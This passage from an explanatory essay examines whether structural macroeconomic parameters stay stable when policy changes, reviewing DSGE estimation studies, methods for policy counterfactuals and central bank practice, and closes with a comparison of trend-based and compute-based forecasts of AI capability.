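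### Forward-looking models that proved less stable

A structural model is an improvement only if its parameters stay fixed when policy changes. Estrella and Fuhrer (1999), in *Are “Deep” Parameters Stable?*, tested this for three small models of the American economy, using data from 1966 to 1997. They later published the work as *Monetary Policy Shifts and the Stability of Monetary Policy Models* (2003). Each model has an equation for inflation, one for the output gap and a rule for the Federal Reserve's interest rate. In the backward-looking model, inflation and output depend on the past. In the forward-looking model, which other economists had derived from the decisions of households and firms, they depend on what people expect for the next quarter. The third model adds persistent shocks to the forward-looking one, which helps it fit the data.

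Estrella and Fuhrer divided the data at October 1979, when the Federal Reserve changed its operating procedures under its new chairman, Paul Volcker. They let the interest rate rule change at that date and tested whether the other two equations had changed as well. They found little evidence of a change in the backward-looking model, but strong evidence of one in the forward-looking models, which economists had designed to stay fixed when policy changed. If the equations had not changed, differences as large as those they found would occur 35% of the time for the backward-looking model, 0.15% of the time for the forward-looking model with persistent shocks, and practically never for the simple forward-looking model.

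However, the simple forward-looking model was a poor example of forward-looking models. Even in the years used to estimate it, its predictions of inflation had a correlation of −0.75 with actual inflation. Its instability came entirely from the constant terms, and it fit so badly otherwise that a test was unlikely to detect changes in the other coefficients. When Estrella and Fuhrer corrected for sample size, the 0.15% for the third model rose to 11%, which is no longer strong evidence of a shift.

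The backward-looking model's advantage also depended on fixing the date of the break in advance. A search for the most likely date found a break in that model too, in 1983, with about a 2% probability that it was due to chance. None of the three models was stable when the interest rate rule was tested together with the other equations.

These results show that deriving an equation from optimizing behaviour doesn't guarantee that it is stable, though they don't show that reduced forms are generally more stable than structural models. Rudebusch cites two further cases in which researchers rejected stability, for an investment equation derived from firms' optimization and for a complete optimizing model of the economy. Estrella and Fuhrer concluded that economists should test every model for stability before using it for policy. They added that passing the test shows stability only under the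 kinds of policy change that have already happened. Haavelmo had the same worry about relations that last because nothing has disturbed them.

### Why a "deep" parameter might move

In 2007 Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Juan Rubio-Ramírez estimated a larger DSGE model of the United States and let its parameters drift over time. The people in the model know about the drift and take it into account. The two economists found strong evidence of changes in the parameters for the Federal Reserve's rule and for how often firms and workers reset prices and wages. The changes in price and wage setting were correlated with inflation.

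Smets and Wouters's model fixes the chance that a firm can reset its price. If firms instead decide when to reset their prices, one would expect them to do so sooner when inflation is high, because a firm that keeps its price for a year loses little at 2% inflation and a lot at 15%. The chance that the model treats as fixed would then be a result of firms' decisions under a particular policy, like the coefficients Lucas criticized.

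The consequences could be large. In the simplest version of the theory, the effect of firms' costs on inflation is proportional to

(1 − ξ)² / ξ

where ξ is the chance that a firm keeps its old price for another quarter. This assumes that firms care about the next quarter nearly as much as the present one. Smets and Wouters estimated ξ at 0.66, which gives 0.18. If higher inflation led firms to reset their prices every two quarters on average, ξ would be 0.5 and the expression would equal 0.5. Inflation would respond to costs almost three times as strongly, and a central bank that had relied on the old estimate would badly underestimate the effect.

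A correlation between drifting parameters and inflation doesn't prove that monetary policy moved the parameters, because a parameter that is free to drift can also absorb the effects of errors elsewhere in the model. A parameter that moves for that reason is still a poor basis for predicting what a new policy would do.

Parameters can also shift when no individual has changed. Yongsung Chang, Sun-Bin Kim and Frank Schorfheide showed this in 2013 with a simulated economy of many different households, who can't fully insure themselves against bad luck and who either work or don't. They ran the simulation under several tax and spending policies and fitted a standard model with a single representative household to the data from each. The estimates of that household's preferences and of the technology changed with the policy. The resulting errors in predicting policy effects were large compared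 with the model's stated uncertainty.

Suppose, for example, that 60 of 100 people will work for any take-home wage of at least 10 dollars an hour, and that 10 won't work at any wage on offer. The other 30 have minimum take-home wages spread evenly between 14 and 17 dollars. The wage before tax is 20 dollars and the tax is 20%, so take-home pay is 16 dollars and 80 people work. A 1% rise in take-home pay would bring in another 1.6 people, or 2% of those working. An economist who treats the population as one household would conclude that labour supply has an elasticity of 2, meaning that it changes by 2% for each 1% change in take-home pay.

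The government then raises the tax to 40%, and take-home pay falls to 12 dollars. With an elasticity of 2, employment should fall to 45, but it falls only to 60, because everyone who was close to quitting has quit. A further small cut in pay would have no effect, so an economist who estimated the elasticity under the new tax would get 0. The elasticity that seemed to describe the representative household's preferences has changed from 2 to 0, though each person's preferences are the same as before.

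This problem weakens the claim that the parameters of a single household stay fixed when policy changes because they describe preferences. It doesn't count against structural modelling in general, since a model of the 100 people would predict employment correctly.

### Estimating a model from its own data

Economists can't tell whether a parameter has changed unless they can estimate it. In 2022 the statisticians Daniel McDonald and Cosma Shalizi tested whether the parameters of the Smets and Wouters model can be estimated under ideal conditions, using simulated data in which the model is exactly right and its parameters never change. They fitted the model to American data, used it to simulate up to 275 years of quarterly data, and then estimated it again from the simulation, starting the search at the true parameter values. They repeated the exercise 100 times.

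They reported that the forecasts improved until the model had about 100 years of data, then stopped improving, with errors slightly larger than the true parameters would have produced. Many parameter estimates were close to the truth, but others settled on wrong values or never settled. The estimate of how readily people work more when wages rise was about 93% too low. The data contained almost no information on how closely wages follow past inflation.

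The economics blog Marginal Revolution presented the results that year as *A Big and Embarrassing Challenge to DSGE Models*. Within weeks, other researchers found errors in the code. The Japanese blog himaginary (2022) reproduces an analysis by one of them, Josh Brault. McDonald and Shalizi's program scaled each simulated shock by its standard deviation twice instead of once, so a shock meant to have a standard deviation of 0.5 had one of 0.25. The estimated standard deviations were close to the squares of the supposed true values. The procedure had therefore recovered the standard deviations actually in the data, but McDonald and Shalizi had counted this as a failure.

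The mistake doesn't obviously explain the error in the labour supply parameter, because smaller shocks don't change households' preferences. Brault also found a typing error that gave the same value to two unrelated parameters, the share of fixed costs in production and the central bank's response to inflation. He didn't know how much this had affected the results.

In December 2022 Shalizi added a notice to *Your Favorite DSGE Sucks* (2022), his blog post about the paper. He acknowledged that the bugs affected all the numerical results and promised to rerun everything. He remained fairly confident of the general pattern because he and McDonald had seen similar behaviour in an older DSGE model with standard software. As of July 2026 the post contained no corrected results, so the published numbers deserve little weight.

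Other researchers' experience is mixed. Participants on a forum for users of Dynare, a program for solving DSGE models, discussed the paper in a thread titled *Empirical Macroeconomics and DSGE Modeling in Statistical Perspective*. One said he didn't trust the paper, because similar exercises by other economists had worked well. Another pointed out that modellers already know some parameters can't be estimated and fix them in advance, as Smets and Wouters did with five of theirs.

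McDonald and Shalizi were also wrong to think that nobody had run such tests before. In *Testing DSGE models by indirect inference and other methods*, Le, Meenagh and colleagues had already used simulated data from versions of the Smets and Wouters model to compare ways of testing it.

The narrower claim that data provide little information about some structural parameters has better support. Beltran and Draper (2016), in *Estimating dynamic macroeconomic models*, used simulations and changes in the priors to find such parameters even in a fairly simple DSGE model. Estimates can also depend on the method. *Local projections vs VARs for structural parameter estimation* takes the Smets and Wouters model as the truth and compares two common ways of measuring how the economy responds to a shock. In small samples, matching the model to the responses from one method or the other leads to different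 structural estimates.

McDonald and Shalizi also used their simulations to test whether the Lucas critique applies to the DSGE model itself. They found that errors in some estimates of preferences and price setting were correlated with errors in the estimates of the central bank's rule, with the highest correlation at 0.43. They suggested that the structural parameters might therefore depend on policy. But the bank's true rule was the same in every simulation, so the correlation can't show whether households would behave differently under another rule. It shows that the two sets of parameters are hard to estimate separately from the data, which is an identification problem.

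### Swapping the series

Their other, more original test was to swap the labels on the variables. A VAR works equally well after a swap, because if a researcher switches inflation and wages, the same coefficients appear in different places. In a structural model, each variable has its own role, so false labels should ruin the fit. Shalizi compares mislabeling the variables in a structural model to entering hares as the predators and lynxes as the prey in a predator-prey model.

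The Smets and Wouters model uses seven data series, which can be assigned to its seven variables in 5,040 ways, only one of which is correct. For each assignment, McDonald and Shalizi estimated the model on 200 quarters of data and forecast the next 51. The table shows the percentage of the 5,039 wrong assignments that did better than the correct one.

| Measure | Wrong assignments that did better (%) |
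|---|---|
| Squared forecast error, as an average percentage change from the correct assignment's | 38 |
| Squared forecast error, relative to how much each series varies | 51 |
| Probability the model gave to what happened in the 51 quarters | 8 |
| Fit to the first 200 quarters, with a penalty for departing from the priors | 0 |

By the third measure, the best assignment labelled the output data as inflation, the wage data as output, the inflation data as consumption and the consumption data as wages. McDonald and Shalizi concluded that a model that forecasts better with the wrong labels is unlikely to have captured anything essential about the economy.

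The last row gives the model only limited support. No wrong assignment fit the first 200 quarters better than the correct one, but 19% of the wrong ones came within 10% of its score. Smets and Wouters also chose their priors knowing which series belonged where, so the penalty favours the correct labels.

The recession of 2008 and 2009, which fell within the 51 quarters, may explain much of the result in the first two rows. Even ten years later, the correctly labelled model was still forecasting a much stronger recovery than the one that occurred. Its error relative to the variation in the series was 1.39, whereas a constant forecast at each series' average would score about 1. An assignment that enters output as inflation may forecast better because the model no longer forces output to share a trend with consumption, investment and wages. If so, the test found a real fault in the model's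 assumption about long-run growth, but that fault might not affect its account of how people respond to policy.

The coding errors are a further reason for caution. The double scaling concerned simulated data and shouldn't affect this test, but the typing error was in the program that solves the model. McDonald and Shalizi's parameter estimates also differ from Smets and Wouters's. Their longer run of data could explain some of the difference, but until someone repeats the test with corrected code, it's hard to know whether they tested the same model as Smets and Wouters. The test is worth repeating, and researchers could apply it to any structural model with several data series.

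### Whether a correct model must forecast well

The argument from swapped labels assumes that a model with the right causal structure will also forecast well, but Edge and Gürkaynak argued that good monetary policy would make even a correct model forecast poorly. McDonald and Shalizi cited them for the claim that VARs forecast much better than DSGE models, yet Edge and Gürkaynak's DSGE model had smaller errors than their Bayesian VAR.

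Shalizi accepts part of that reply in his online notes, *Dynamic Stochastic General Equilibrium Models in Macroeconomics (DSGEs)* (2010). He grants that even the true model would show little forecasting ability for a system under control, but he asks why anyone should then trust the model about policies nobody has tried. He would be impressed if DSGE models clearly beat a constant or a no-change forecast when the economy was out of control, but he says they don't.

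Large errors alone don't refute a model, because even a correct model can make them when policy is good. But if a model and its parameter values are exactly right, no other forecast from the same data can have a smaller squared error on average. A correct model with badly estimated parameters can lose to a false one, as the equation with 29 coefficients did, and any model can lose by chance over a short period. When nothing can be predicted, a correct model and a nonsensical one will perform about equally well, and each will win roughly half the time.

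That explanation doesn't fully account for the figures of 38% and 51%, because the errors behind them were not close to equal. By the first measure in the table, the best wrong assignment had an average squared error of 0.39 for output, against 2.32 for the correct assignment. Both had an error of 0.06 for inflation. McDonald and Shalizi picked that wrong assignment out of 5,039 after seeing the results, which exaggerates the gap. Even so, good monetary policy could explain the tie on inflation, which a central bank tries to control, but not why the correct assignment's error for output was about six times as large.

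Shalizi's claim about periods when the economy was out of control is slightly too strong. The DSGE model with credit markets did forecast better during financial stress, though only relative to the version without them. His question is still fair. If good policy makes a model's forecasting record uninformative, its users need other evidence that its parameters are right, such as records of how often firms change their prices, and that evidence has to come from times when policy was different.

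## Whether policy analysis needs a full structural model

Nobody has shown that every parameter of a large structural model stays fixed when policy changes, but few policy questions depend on every parameter. Marschak's tax example illustrates the advice to answer a question with as few assumptions as possible, which Heckman (2010) calls "Marschak's maxim" in *Building Bridges Between Structural and Program Evaluation Approaches to Evaluating Policy*. Economists often need only some combination of structural parameters, which may be much easier to estimate than each parameter separately.

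The market from the prankster example shows what such a combination looks like. True demand was q = 100 − 2p and true supply was q = 10 + p. A tax on sellers lowers sales by two thirds of a unit per dollar, a figure that combines the two slopes as (2 × 1)/(2 + 1). Suppose an official has only sales records, which show that sales fell by 2 units whenever the cost of trucking the crop to market rose by 3 dollars. She can correctly predict that a tax of 9 dollars will reduce sales from 40 to 34 without knowing either slope. A demand slope of 1 with a supply slope of 2 would have produced the same records. But she has to assume that sellers treat a dollar of tax like a dollar of trucking costs.

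She can't use her records to predict the effect of a price ceiling of 25 dollars, because sellers would offer 35 units if the supply slope is 1 and 30 if it is 2. Heckman credits the economist Leonid Hurwicz with the clearest definition of "structural", published in 1962. Hurwicz defined a relation as structural for a given class of policies if it stays the same under all of them. By that definition, the relation between sales and sellers' costs is structural for taxes on sellers but not for price ceilings.

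### Modest interventions

Sims had replied to Lucas that most policy decisions are of a kind people already expect. Leeper and Zha (2003), in *Modest policy interventions*, turned this into something a central bank can check. They separate the direct effect of a policy action, which is what happens if people keep believing the usual policy is in force, from the expectations-formation effect, which comes from people changing that belief. A VAR leaves out the second effect.

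Economists can't observe the belief, so Leeper and Zha measure how unusual the action would look. They write the action as a series of surprises, meaning departures from the central bank's usual behaviour, and use the VAR to add up the effects. They then divide the total by the typical size of the effect of random surprises over the same period. If the result is close to or above 2, ignoring its sign, the action is not modest, and they advise against trusting the VAR.

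The measure depends heavily on whether surprises persist. Suppose each month's surprise has a typical size of 1 and permanently changes the price level by its own size. Random surprises partly cancel, so after 48 months their total is typically about 7 (the square root of 48). If the central bank instead chooses a surprise of two thirds every month, the total is 32 and the score is 4.6. A single surprise of 2, followed by normal policy, scores only 0.3.

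Leeper and Zha simulated an economy in which the money supply grows by about 3% a year under one regime and 13% under another, and people have to infer the regime from past growth. A surprise of two thirds every month for four years reduced people's confidence that they were in the low-growth regime from 98% to 4%. By the end, the change in beliefs had lowered output by nearly 4%, which cancelled the direct effect. When the same total surprise came in the first four months, people briefly became almost certain the regime had changed, but abandoned that belief once money growth slowed. A VAR would have been misleading in those first months, but after four years the episode's effect on beliefs hardly mattered for output or prices.

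The score can also give a false alarm. With regimes of 6.4% and 9.4%, which Leeper and Zha based on American data, the sustained intervention still scored about 4.5 for prices, but beliefs barely changed. A low score doesn't guarantee that beliefs will remain stable either, since people who already doubt the current regime may need little to change their minds.

In September 1990 the Federal Reserve's interest rate was 8.2%. Leeper and Zha's VAR implied that holding it there for four years would require larger and larger departures from the Federal Reserve's usual behaviour. This policy scored about −7 for output. The result is a practical warning because central banks have often based forecasts on a constant interest rate.

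Two possible paths for the rate over the next four months were both modest, with no score above 1.5 in either direction. The rate fell to 6.9% on one path, as it actually did, and rose to 8.95% on the other. The VAR's estimated chance that output would shrink in 1991 was 27% with the lower rates and 53% with the higher ones. Its estimated chance that inflation would stay below 5.5% in both 1992 and 1993 was 36% with the lower rates and 57% with the higher ones. A modest intervention can therefore matter a good deal. But the forecast can still be inaccurate when the intervention is modest. Even with the actual rates, the VAR gave a 64% chance that inflation would reach 5.5% in at least one of those years, and inflation fell to about 3% by 1992.

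The method also needs some structure. To separate the Federal Reserve's surprises from its normal responses, Leeper and Zha assumed that the Fed can't react within the month to output, consumer prices or unemployment, because it hasn't yet seen the figures. They identified the policy equation and a money demand equation, and left the rest of the economy in reduced form.

### A new rule built from old surprises

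Lucas was concerned with the effects of lasting changes in policy rules, which a test for modest interventions mostly excludes. McKay and Wolf (2023), in *What Can Time-Series Regressions Tell Us About Policy Counterfactuals?*, proved that in a broad class of models, economists can work out even these effects from measured responses to policy surprises, without knowing the models' equations.

Suppose the effects of an oil shock last two years. The central bank currently sets its interest rate at 1.2 times inflation, with both measured in percentage points above normal. An economist wants to know what would have happened if the bank had followed a rule of 2 times inflation and everyone had known it. She has used past data to measure the effects of the oil shock under the current rule, of a surprise rise in this year's rate, and of news this year that next year's rate will be higher. The numbers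 in the table are invented.

| | Inflation, year 1 | Inflation, year 2 | Interest rate, year 1 | Interest rate, year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil shock under the current rule | 2 | 1 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| Effect of a surprise rise of 1 in year 1 | −0.5 | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| Effect of news in year 1 of a rise of 1 in year 2 | −1.25 | −0.5 | 0 | +1 |
| Oil shock under the new rule | 1.35 | 0.8 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
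| Oil shock with a fresh surprise each year | 1.6 | 0.8 | 3.2 | 1.6 |

She looks for a combination of the two surprises, both known in year 1, that makes the interest rate twice inflation in both years. This gives her two equations with two unknowns. If x is the extra rise in year 1 and z the extra rise in year 2, then

2.4 + x = 2 × (2 − 0.5x − 1.25z)

1.2 + z = 2 × (1 − 0.5z)

The second equation gives a z of 0.4, and the first then gives an x of 0.3. Adding the effects of these surprises to those of the oil shock gives inflation of 1.35 and then 0.8. An economist who knew the underlying spending and pricing equations and solved them under the new rule would get the same answer.

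The last row comes from an older method by Sims and Zha, which uses only surprises about the current rate, with a new one each year. The rate is again twice inflation in both years, but in year 1 people still expect the old rule to apply in year 2. Inflation in year 1 therefore falls less, to 1.6, and the bank has to raise its rate further. Lucas warned about this mistake, and McKay and Wolf avoid it because their surprises all arrive at the start, so people expect the whole new path.

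The result depends on an assumption like the official's about taxes and trucking costs, which is that households and firms care only about the interest rates they expect, not whether a rule or a one-off decision produces them. The Smets and Wouters model satisfies this assumption, as do newer models with many different households and some in which people forecast badly. The economist doesn't need to know the current rule.

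The assumption fails when people use policy to infer something they can't observe directly. Lucas's seller, for example, couldn't tell a rise in demand for her product from a rise in all prices. How she interprets a price depends on how the central bank usually behaves, so her response changes with the policy rule. McKay and Wolf's result therefore doesn't cover the mechanism behind Lucas's best-known example.

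They also assume that the private sector's equations are linear, so that a surprise twice as large has twice the effect, whatever the state of the economy. This may be reasonable for comparing two policies that stabilize the economy around the same averages, but it is much less reasonable for a higher inflation target, which changes those averages. A floor on interest rates need not be a problem, because it makes policy non-linear but not the way people respond to it.

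McKay and Wolf describe their counterfactuals as robust to the Lucas critique, which is correct within this class of models, but the proof can't show that the real economy belongs to the class. If firms reset their prices more often under the new rule, the measured responses will no longer apply, and surprises observed under the old rule won't reveal the change.

The other limitation is a lack of data. An interest rate path of two years required two different surprises, and a path of 40 quarters would in general require 40. McKay and Wolf had two from well-known studies, one that affected interest rates briefly and one that affected them more gradually. They chose the mixture of the two that came closest to satisfying the new rule and checked how far it was from doing so.

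They applied this to a shock that makes investment less productive. Two surprises were enough to imitate several rules well, including a standard rule that responds to inflation and output, and a target for national income in current dollars. But the closest imitation of a constant interest rate still had the rate falling considerably. The other imitations worked well partly because the effects of this shock fade fairly quickly, so the rules called for mostly short-lived changes in interest rates.

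### Where structure is still needed

Caravello, McKay and Wolf (2026), in *Evaluating Monetary Policy Counterfactuals*, found that nearly all the policy surprises economists have measured move interest rates only for a short time, including those that economists label as news about future policy. They therefore estimate the effects of short-lived changes from data and use structural models only for changes that are far in the future or long-lasting. Their method also needs a forecast under the existing policy, which can come from a VAR.

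This method leaves out much of what critics dislike in DSGE models. The economist doesn't have to decide whether a shock to wages comes from bargaining power or a taste for leisure. She needs good forecasts and correct estimates of how the economy responds to policy. In a test on data simulated from the Smets and Wouters model, a researcher who knew those responses and used only output, inflation and interest rates predicted the effects of a new policy rule almost exactly, even though three series aren't enough to identify the model's seven shocks.

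Caravello and colleagues fitted four models to the measured effects. One has a representative household, and another has many households with different incomes. The other two are versions of these in which firms and unions give less weight to the future when they set prices and wages. These firms and unions give news about the next quarter 65% of its full weight, and news about four quarters ahead 18%. All four fit the data about equally well.

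For some questions the choice of model mattered little. Caravello and colleagues asked how the American economy would have behaved from 1960 to 2019 if the Federal Reserve had given equal weight to steadying inflation, output and changes in its interest rate. The actual standard deviation of output was about 3.1%. They estimate that the policy would have reduced it to 2.2% using the measured responses alone, and to between 1.5% and 1.8% using the four models. They call the estimate without a model relatively accurate, though perhaps it is more precise to say that it shows most of the improvement, since its reduction is between 60% and 72% of the models'. The estimates with and without the models were closer for the recession of 2007 to 2009, when the same policy would have cut interest rates to about −5% if they had had no floor.

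The inflation of 2021 was different because forecasts in the middle of that year implied that it would last, so the effects of distant interest rates mattered. In the two models where people look fully ahead, the best policy was to set interest rates lower than forecast at first and let real rates rise later. Firms would anticipate the later tightening and raise prices less right away, with little loss of output. In the model with a representative household and firms that discount the future, the best policy was to raise rates somewhat more than forecast, which lowered inflation slightly and reduced output somewhat. The measured responses alone were too imprecise to show which policy was best.

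So two models that fit the same evidence implied opposite next moves for a central bank. This is Koopmans's identification problem again. Caravello and colleagues had to choose the figure of 65% themselves, because it can barely be estimated from the effects of short-lived rate changes. Analyzing long-lasting policies requires structural assumptions, but the available data can't show which ones are right. Whether the model had one household or many made almost no difference, so Caravello and colleagues suggest that economists give more attention to how people form expectations.

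### Checking one decision

A central bank may only want to know whether its current plan could be better. Barnichon and Mesters (2023), in *A Sufficient Statistics Approach for Macro Policy*, show that the bank can detect a plan that falls short of its own goals, and often correct it, using only a forecast of its objectives under the plan and the effects of policy surprises on those objectives.

Suppose the bank wants to minimise the squared gap between inflation and its target plus the squared gap between unemployment and its desired level. Under its current plan, it forecasts that inflation will be 1 point too high and unemployment exactly right. If raising the interest rate by 1 point lowers inflation by 0.4 points and raises unemployment by 0.3, the best change to the plan is a rise of 1.6 points. This would leave inflation 0.36 points too high and unemployment 0.48 points too high, reducing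 the sum of squares from 1 to 0.36.

The calculation needs an accurate forecast but no model of households or firms. This weakens the usual division of labour, in which reduced-form models forecast and structural models advise on policy. *Policy evaluation with sufficient macro statistics* (Barnichon and Mesters, 2026) applies these methods to the European Central Bank's record from 1999 to 2023.

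### What central banks use

Central banks rarely rely on only one kind of model. The Federal Reserve's staff forecast relies largely on judgement, and the staff use several models to check it and to explore alternatives. The main one since 1996 has been FRB/US, which replaced a descendant of the Federal Reserve-MIT model. Economists call it semi-structural because theory determines where spending, prices and employment should end up, while the data have more influence over how quickly they get there.

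In a simplified spending equation, theory might imply that a rise in expected lifetime income increases households' desired spending from 100 to 110. If the data show that households close a fifth of the gap each quarter, spending rises to 102 in the first quarter and 103.6 in the second. In a DSGE model, that speed would have to follow from something like the habits that Smets and Wouters assume. FRB/US is more flexible, which helps it fit the data, but its estimated speeds may be more likely to change when policy does.

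The staff can also switch how people in FRB/US form expectations. In one version, people forecast with a small VAR based on past data, and in another they know how the whole model works. Simulating a policy both ways shows roughly how much the Lucas critique matters for it. If the results are similar, the staff don't need to settle how people form expectations. The Bank of Canada and the European Central Bank have likewise used large semi-structural models alongside DSGE models.

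In 2004, Marco Del Negro and Frank Schorfheide combined the approaches differently, using a DSGE model instead of the Minnesota prior as the prior for a VAR. In effect, they add artificial data from the DSGE model to the real data and estimate the VAR on both. Suppose the real data imply a coefficient of 0.7 and the model implies 0.9. With one artificial observation for every four real ones, the estimate is about 0.74, and with equal numbers it is 0.8. The result is an ordinary VAR if they add no artificial data, and it behaves like the DSGE model if they add a very large amount.

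Their VAR forecast better than one without a prior and was competitive with one with the Minnesota prior. The best fit came from an intermediate amount of artificial data, which suggests that the theory was useful but wrong in places. Policy analysis is harder, because the economist has to decide what happens to the VAR's corrections to the theory when policy changes. In 2009 Del Negro and Schorfheide showed that the predicted effects of a new interest rate rule are sensitive to this choice. The corrections come from data generated under the old policy, so they may not apply under a new one.

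In 2011 the Bank of England put a DSGE model called COMPASS at the centre of its forecasting, supported by many other models. After the inflation of 2021 and 2022, it asked Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, to review its methods. In his April 2024 report, he concluded that large errors had probably been inevitable and that other forecasters had made similar ones. But he also found that the Bank's software was badly out of date and that COMPASS had significant shortcomings, which staff had to make up for with judgement and improvised fixes. He recommended replacing the model or thoroughly revising it.

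Bernanke also wanted the Bank to put less emphasis on its central forecast, which assumes that interest rates will follow the path financial markets expect, even though the Bank's policymakers may not intend to follow it. He recommended publishing alternative scenarios that show how policy might respond if the economy developed differently. The Bank agreed to act on all twelve of his recommendations, though replacing its software and models would take longer than changing what it published. In May 2025 it published one scenario in which uncertainty held back spending and another in which inflation was more persistent, and in November 2025 it began to publish a short statement of each policymaker's reasoning.

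Scenarios like these need some structure, though not necessarily a DSGE model. To ask what happens if wages respond more strongly to past inflation, an economist needs a wage equation she can change while leaving the others alone. She has one in a semi-structural model but not in an ordinary VAR.

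## How compute-based and direct forecasts of AI are built

To estimate how a chip shortage would affect AI progress, a forecaster likewise needs a model that includes chips. Compute-based forecasts include them, but direct extrapolation leaves them out, and its supporters see that as an advantage.

### METR's straight line

METR's researchers fit the equation

log(time horizon) = α + β × release date

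by least squares. On a logarithmic scale equal distances are equal multiples, so a straight line means that the horizon doubles at regular intervals. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* fitted the line to 12 leading models released between 2019 and early 2025. The earliest, OpenAI's GPT-2, had a horizon of 2 seconds, and OpenAI's o3 had one of 110 minutes. The estimated doubling time was 207 days, with a 95% range of 166 to 240 days.

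The paper extended the line to a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, because new employees often start to be useful after about a month. The central estimate was mid-2029, with an 80% range about two years wide that reflects only noise in the data. The paper attributes most of the uncertainty to possible changes in the trend and to differences between its tasks and ordinary work.

Fitting the line requires only past horizons and their dates. A forecaster who uses it doesn't have to predict chip production, spending or the discovery of better algorithms, so can't get them wrong. Sims's VAR had the same advantage over a structural equation that needed a forecast of investment. If all the inputs keep growing as they have, the slope already includes their combined effect.

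The forecast date also depends much more on the doubling time than on the starting horizon. METR measured a horizon of 39 minutes for OpenAI's o1. A horizon of one working month is about 8 doublings from there, or 4.8 years at 218 days per doubling. The date would be 0.6 years later if o1's true horizon were half as long, because that adds one doubling, and 4.8 years later if the doubling time were twice as long.

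METR seems to have measured the slope fairly well. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, although a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. The longest tasks are a weak point, because when METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 that take eight hours or more. It also found the trend somewhat sensitive to which tasks it included. If its estimates for long tasks are systematically too high or too low, the recent slope is wrong as well. METR warned in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that set of tasks.

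Extending a trend requires choosing a curve and a period. METR chose an exponential curve because it fitted the horizons better than straight-line or hyperbolic growth. It rejected a logistic curve, which starts out like an exponential and then levels off, because growth had shown no sign of slowing and the early part of such a curve gives almost no information about its ceiling. That is a good reason not to estimate a ceiling from these data, but it isn't evidence that there is none. Using only models from 2024 gave a doubling time of 143 days. At that rate, the horizon would grow from one hour to a working month in 2.9 years, compared with 4.2 years at 207 days per doubling.

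*METR Time Horizons*, a blog post about METR's update of January 2026, put recent growth at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It forecast that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes, took up a sizable share of compute. A small part of a budget can grow faster than the whole only for a limited time. If reinforcement learning uses 5% of compute and total compute grows fourfold a year, reinforcement learning can grow tenfold a year for only about three years before it uses all the compute. This argument may or may not be right, but it is about inputs, and nobody could derive it by extending the trend line.

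### Tasks with no trend to extend

In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, an essay for Epoch AI, Erdil (2025) accepts that extrapolation is often the more reliable method for tasks that AI can already do with some competence, but objects to using it for tasks that AI can't do yet. He reproduces a table from a 2016 magazine article about what AI could and couldn't do. The table omits programming, mathematics, image generation and answering questions, which were among AI's most prominent abilities by 2025. If every AI scores close to zero on a test, a straight line through the scores may put success decades or centuries away, but past scores on such tests have not followed straight lines.

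Erdil's main target is a 2024 estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI would raise economic output by about 0.7% over ten years. Acemoglu took 20% of tasks to be exposed to language models and 23% of those to be worth automating, or 4.6% of all tasks. A 15% cost saving on each of these tasks gives a total saving of about 0.7%. Erdil thinks this is reasonable for improved versions of 2024's language models, but he expects most of the economic gains to come from tasks that those models couldn't do at all.

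Erdil prefers to ask what resources a task requires, using the human brain as a guide. The brain performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a person has lived for about a billion seconds by the age of 30, so 10²⁴ operations should be enough to train an AI that learns as efficiently as a person. The largest training runs passed that level around 2023. On this view, developers still lack an algorithm as good as the brain's. Erdil assumes that the computing needed to find one lies between what developers had already used, at most about 10³⁰ operations, and 10⁴⁵, his upper limit for what evolution could have used. He treats every order of magnitude in that range as equally likely, so a thousandfold increase in computing by 2030 would cover 3 of the 15 orders of magnitude and give a 20% chance of success. He halves this to allow for errors in the model, then argues that the true chance is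 significantly higher than 10%, because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more compute.

The objection is convincing for abilities that nobody can yet measure. The alternative is much weaker, because the 20% comes almost entirely from spreading the probability evenly over a huge range. METR's measure also avoids part of the problem because its tasks run from seconds to many hours, so an AI that fails every long task still has a horizon, and the horizon can grow. But the tasks mostly involve software. According to a later note for METR by one of the time horizon paper's main authors, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require using a computer by sight.

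### From dollars to capability

Compute-based forecasters estimate how much effective compute a capability requires and when developers will have that much. The best-known example, Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors", forecast transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Cotra combined six hypotheses that tied the compute requirement to biology, such as one based on the computing a brain does while a person grows up. She then projected spending, the price of computing and the efficiency of algorithms to get a median date of 2050. Epoch AI thought the report had probably influenced AI safety researchers greatly. The blog Cold Takes called its method the best available for a best guess, but noted that, unlike climate modelling, it lacked decades of work by many experts.

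An interactive model that Epoch AI published in 2023 shows the arithmetic. Developers can train transformative AI in year t if

A(t) × I(t) × F(t) > T

Here I is the cost of the largest training run in dollars, F is the number of operations a dollar buys, A is the efficiency of algorithms relative to the starting year, and T is the requirement. Epoch put the largest run of 2023 at 61 million dollars and F at 4 × 10¹⁷, which gives about 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations. If spending doubles every year, a dollar buys 30% more operations each year, and algorithms become 2.5 times as efficient each year, effective compute grows 6.5-fold a year. Developers then reach a requirement of 10³¹ operations in about 7 years. If spending stops growing after three years and the other two trends continue, they need about 9 years.

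A forecaster can't do that calculation with METR's line, and it is the main attraction of the compute-based approach. But she has to know T, and someone has to explain where it comes from. Epoch used a scaling law, a formula fitted to the performance of past language models:

L = L₀ + a/N^0.34 + b/D^0.28

L is the model's average error in predicting the next piece of text, N is the number of adjustable parameters in the model, and D is the amount of text it learns from. As N and D grow, the error falls towards L₀, and a judge needs more text to tell the model's writing from a human expert's. Epoch set the requirement at the point where a judge would need about as much text as a scientific paper contains. Because human judges are worse at this than an ideal judge, Epoch applied a correction factor with a median of 53, which it took from a poll of its staff and called perhaps the most subjective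 number in its forecasting model. The median date for transformative AI was 2029, with an 80% range of 2025 to 2084.

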